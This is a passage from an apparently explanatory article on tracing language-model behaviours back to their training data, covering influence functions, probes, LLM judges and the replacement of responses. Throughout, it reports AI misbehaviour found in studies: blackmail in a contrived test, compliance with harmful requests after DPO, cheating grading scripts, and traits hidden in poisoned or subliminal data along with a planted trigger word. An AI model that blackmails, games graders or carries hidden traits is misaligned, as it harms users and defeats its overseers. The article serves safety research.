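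The most influential examples also differed from model to model. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally worked less well than using OLMo's own scores. For advice about cars, most models' rankings correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A developer therefore can't simply reuse the list of influential documents from somebody else's model.

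Influence scores also depend on what the investigator aims them at. If she aims them at one answer, the top documents may match its incidental details. Kowal and colleagues avoid this with Concept Influence, which measures each document's effect on a trait. They start with a direction v for the trait, such as a persona vector. The product vᵀa(x, θ), which measures how strongly the activations for a test input x show the trait, replaces the test loss in the influence formula:

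influence on the trait = −∇(vᵀa(x, θ̂))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

As before, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) estimates how the model's weights would shift if the training example z counted more in the training loss. The other factor now converts that shift into a change in the trait instead of in the probability of particular words. A positive result means more training on z would strengthen the trait.

For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) for recklessness. If extra weight on one document would shift the activations by (0.2, 0.1), recklessness would increase by 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2. Extra weight on another document might shift them more, by (0.4, −0.3), but leave recklessness unchanged, because 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

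In one of Kowal and colleagues' tests, a model trained on bad data answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the bad part of the dataset. In retraining tests on four datasets, Concept Influence also separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions, and took about the same time to compute.

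However, an investigator may not need gradients when bad data looks bad. Rosser and Lee built a test in 2026 that closely resembles the savings case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Then they used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained.

| Method for choosing what to remove | Risky financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
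|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparing changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | **0.0%** |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | **0.0%** |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read and scored each example. EK-FAC did only slightly better than random choice. The method that compared activations removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but halved the remaining misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter more than others.

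These results suggest that the savings investigator should start by having a language model read the fine-tuning data. Influence scores are more useful when all the examples in a dataset look about equally bad, as in the career advice, or when the harmful examples look harmless.

### A fault that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a fault that OLMo 2 7B developed by accident during direct preference optimization (DPO). This stage of training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

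Before this stage, the model refused requests to, for example, write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused such requests on their own, but it complied much more often when they included an instruction about the form of the response, such as a limit of 50 words.

To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 150 harmful requests of this kind, chosen so that OLMo refused them before DPO and complied afterward. They computed two kinds of difference from the activations of the earlier model:

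behavior difference = a(x, response after DPO) − a(x, response before DPO)

training difference = a(x, accepted response) − a(x, rejected response)

They averaged the behavior differences over the 150 invented requests to get a single direction, which they call a probe. A pair from the real training data ranks high if its difference points the same way, since training on that pair should push the model toward the fault. In the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one refused.

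Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 requests from a public collection of conversations, without lowering the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following. With that many pairs removed, the probe did better than an LLM judge and a gradient-based method, but both beat it at the smallest number of removals tested. Scoring the data cost about $30 in computation with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

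Two other changes worked even better. The responses in the data came from 20 language models, and removing the data from the four worst reduced the fault by 84%. Xiao and Aranguri also kept the top 30,000 pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected labels. This reduced the fault by 78% and slightly lowered the model's mathematics score. Swapping a pair's labels trains the model against compliance, while deleting the pair only removes some of the training toward it.

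### When deleting the data changes little

Rosser and Lee's main experiment had a much less encouraging result. They studied seven behaviors that OLMo 3 7B shows after supervised fine-tuning, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. To save compute, they used a sample of about 25,000 fine-tuning documents and trained only a small set of added weights.

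For each habit, they ranked the documents with EK-FAC, a probe, an LLM judge and methods that compare activations. They retrained the model without the top-ranked 10% or 25% and compared it with one retrained without the same number of randomly chosen documents. When they removed 10%, no method reliably beat random removal, except on refusal. One apparent success, with a probe for mentions of ethical theories, came from a training run that had mostly failed to turn the model into an assistant.

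After Rosser and Lee removed the 10% of documents that each method ranked highest, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. This is surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

Rosser and Lee also trained a model on only coding problems, and all the habits except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker. Refusal seems to have depended on particular documents. The model began to refuse when the coding data also included the documents that the judge and the probe had ranked highest for refusal.

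The cheaply trained model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version, so some habits may have been hard to measure in this experiment. In June 2026, Google DeepMind described a similar problem in Gemini, and its experiments show the cause more clearly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied behaviors that Gemini 3 Flash showed after supervised fine-tuning, including doubting that the year was 2026 when summarizing recent documents and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the Gemini base model on them several times, each time with responses from a different source. Both behaviors appeared when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original responses, which other models had written. Responses from two further models confirmed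 the pattern. Since the prompts were the same each time, the responses must have caused the difference.

To narrow this down, the team divided the 10,000 prompts into groups. For 540 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response involved role-play, and these prompts mattered for blackmail.

| Role-play prompts | All other prompts | Does the trained model blackmail? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Gemini's responses | Yes |
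| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Yes, almost as before |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Yes |
| Olmo's responses | Olmo's responses | No |

The 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date had the same effect on date confusion. In both cases, training on a small part of the data alone could produce the behavior, and replacing the responses in that part could prevent it, but deleting that part had almost no effect. An investigator who had only tested retraining without the role-play data would have concluded that it was irrelevant.

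A third behavior didn't fit this pattern. Gemini expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. The expressed emotion became less intense when the prompts changed, but hardly depended on which model had written the responses. The team calls all these results preliminary.

### Why the behavior survives

One likely reason is that many parts of the data are each enough to cause the behavior. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, almost any 300 examples were enough. Google DeepMind saw something similar when it added small groups of Gemini's responses to a dataset of Olmo's responses. Almost every group made blackmail more common, including a set of refusals that made up less than 1% of the data. If the savings assistant learned recklessness from several such sources, the investigator could correctly identify one, delete it and see no change. Attribution decay in image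 generators may have a similar cause.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the habits also belong together in a persona, a consistent character that a model can adopt. Before fine-tuning, OLMo had already completed a training stage of 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning. It may have learned several assistant characters during that stage, along with their habits. Fine-tuning on any ordinary assistant data, even code, could then bring out a whole character.

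To test this, they made the model from before fine-tuning begin its reasoning with "Okay", as many assistant responses do. It then behaved more like the fine-tuned model on most habits and matched it on some. But it didn't refuse more often, and the two models still differed in their use of bold type and in validating feelings, so fine-tuning had probably taught those three habits. This makes the failure to filter out validating feelings harder to explain.

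If the savings assistant is reckless because it has taken on a brash character, removing every training document about money might not stop the recklessness. Boastful product reviews or overconfident answers about cooking might be enough to bring out that character. Google DeepMind considers this kind of explanation plausible, but the three behaviors it studied responded differently to the same changes, so they probably did not all come from a single Gemini character.

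A third possibility is that the responses contain a signal that people can't see. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to owls, then fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the rest. Anthropic reports that the student then prefers owls more often. The effect also occurs when the data is code or written reasoning, and misalignment can be passed on in the same way.

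*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes that the teacher's outputs lean very slightly toward the trait on average, though not in every case, and that these small leanings add up when the student trains on many outputs. Someone reading the documents one at a time would find nothing to remove. The same paper found much weaker transfer when teacher and student were different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, so Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains its results.

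Traits can nevertheless pass between different models. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) cites work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another even after he had filtered out the documents that obviously showed them. Its own experiments use Phantom Transfer, a training dataset in which a teacher model's bias passes to a student model through responses that don't openly express it.

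Finally, the effect of a document can depend on what else is in the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a system prompt that gave passing the grading script as the only goal. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they added honest examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data involved cheating, the rate under the first prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt didn't change.

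Clarke and colleagues explain that the special prompt and the task always occur together in the cheating examples, so a model trained on those alone can't separate the two. The honest examples have the same kind of task without the prompt, so training on both links the misbehavior to the prompt. The researchers showed this only in small models, with data they had constructed. Still, an investigator who tested a suspicious batch of documents by training on it alone might wrongly conclude that it didn't contribute to the misbehavior.

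### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Several of these explanations also suggest why replacement works better than deletion. If the developer deletes every question about savings from the fine-tuning data, the assistant has no examples of how to answer savers, so its answers to them depend on what it learned from the remaining data. If that data is slightly reckless, its advice to savers becomes reckless too. If the developer instead keeps the questions and replaces the answers with sound ones, training directly counteracts the reckless advice. Google DeepMind adds that replacing data changes the model more than deleting it does, which makes the effect easier to measure.

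Replacing the answers is also a cleaner experiment than deleting the documents, because it changes only the answers the model learns from. Deletion also changes the questions and makes the dataset smaller. Similarly, replacing the sentence about risk in the saver's message isolated its effect better than deleting it.

This approach combines retrieved and synthesized examples. The investigator retrieves the real documents she suspects, has a model without the fault write new responses to the same prompts, and retrains on the changed training set, in which each suspicious document has a counterpart. Phantom Transfer already provides such pairs, with a poisoned and a clean version of the data. Rosser and colleagues report that their GradDiff method can identify the hidden trait in this data even when the investigator doesn't know in advance what it is.

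Replacement training data has to differ from the original in more than surface features. When Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from OLMo's fine-tuning data and left the rest of the text unchanged, the retrained model used bold type as often as before.

Paraphrasing doesn't reliably work either. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained students on correct answers from teachers that differed in their attitude to harm, then repeated the training with answers that other models had paraphrased. With every combination of paraphrasing model and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more than the student of the harm-accepting one. One paraphrasing model had kept about two thirds of the words the researchers examined at points where the teachers' answers diverged. It therefore seems safer to have another model answer the prompts from scratch than to have it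 reword the old answers.

Replacement answers can introduce new problems. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a model trained on another model's responses tended to shift toward that model's scores on blackmail and date confusion. The developer of the savings assistant should therefore check how the model writing the replacement answers behaves on other subjects before using thousands of them.

The developer also has to guess which documents to replace. Google DeepMind's researchers came up with most of their groups by hand, and a person looking for the source of blackmail might not think of role-play. A developer that can't identify the right group but has a probe for the trait could try to limit the trait during training instead. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes a penalty, based on such a probe, that suppressed hidden traits while preserving the student's performance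 on its task.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

These retraining experiments use fixed datasets. It is less clear whether attribution methods work at all in reinforcement learning, where the data changes along with the model. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested them on a behavior with a known cause, training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to respond to the invented word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Nautiyal introduced the link with a few fine-tuning examples, then gave a bonus reward to some rollouts containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

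In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal had confirmed that the bonus mattered. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect in any run. An attribution method should therefore have been able to find the rewarded rollouts.

The methods did no better than ranking rollouts by the size of the gradient alone, which uses no information about the behavior. With either ranking, about 40% of the top rollouts had received the bonus, compared with 9% of rollouts chosen at random.

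The reason is how this kind of training uses rewards. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses all get a reward of 0, the differences are zero and the group doesn't change the model. If one of them gets a bonus of 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so that response gets a value of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. So the bonus creates large gradients whatever behavior it rewards. The methods had identified the steps in which the model was learning something without identifying what it was learning.

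They also had only one combined gradient for each step, so they couldn't tell apart the rollouts in it. Nautiyal therefore calculated separate gradients for new rollouts from a saved copy of the model. A good method should score a rollout with the behavior higher than one without it from the same group, and guessing would do so half the time. After he controlled for the responses' fluency, comparing gradient directions succeeded 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in three training runs. When he generated new rollouts from the second model, the success rate fell from 62% to 53%, so a developer who tried this only once could have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't.

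One result did hold in all three runs. The gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in the expected direction, as long as he compared it with real responses containing the word. The few tokens that matter may get lost among the rest of a long response, so looking at individual tokens might work better than looking at whole rollouts. But this evidence comes from one small model and one artificial word.

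OpenAI avoided this difficulty in the goblin case by looking for the reward that favored goblins, which it could remove without knowing which rollouts had taught the habit. If the savings assistant learned its recklessness through reinforcement learning, the investigator could likewise collect several responses to the same saver and check whether the grader gives higher scores to the ones that recommend borrowing. She could also write a cautious and a reckless answer that are otherwise alike and have the grader score both, which would show whether the grader rewards the recklessness or only the confident tone that comes with it.
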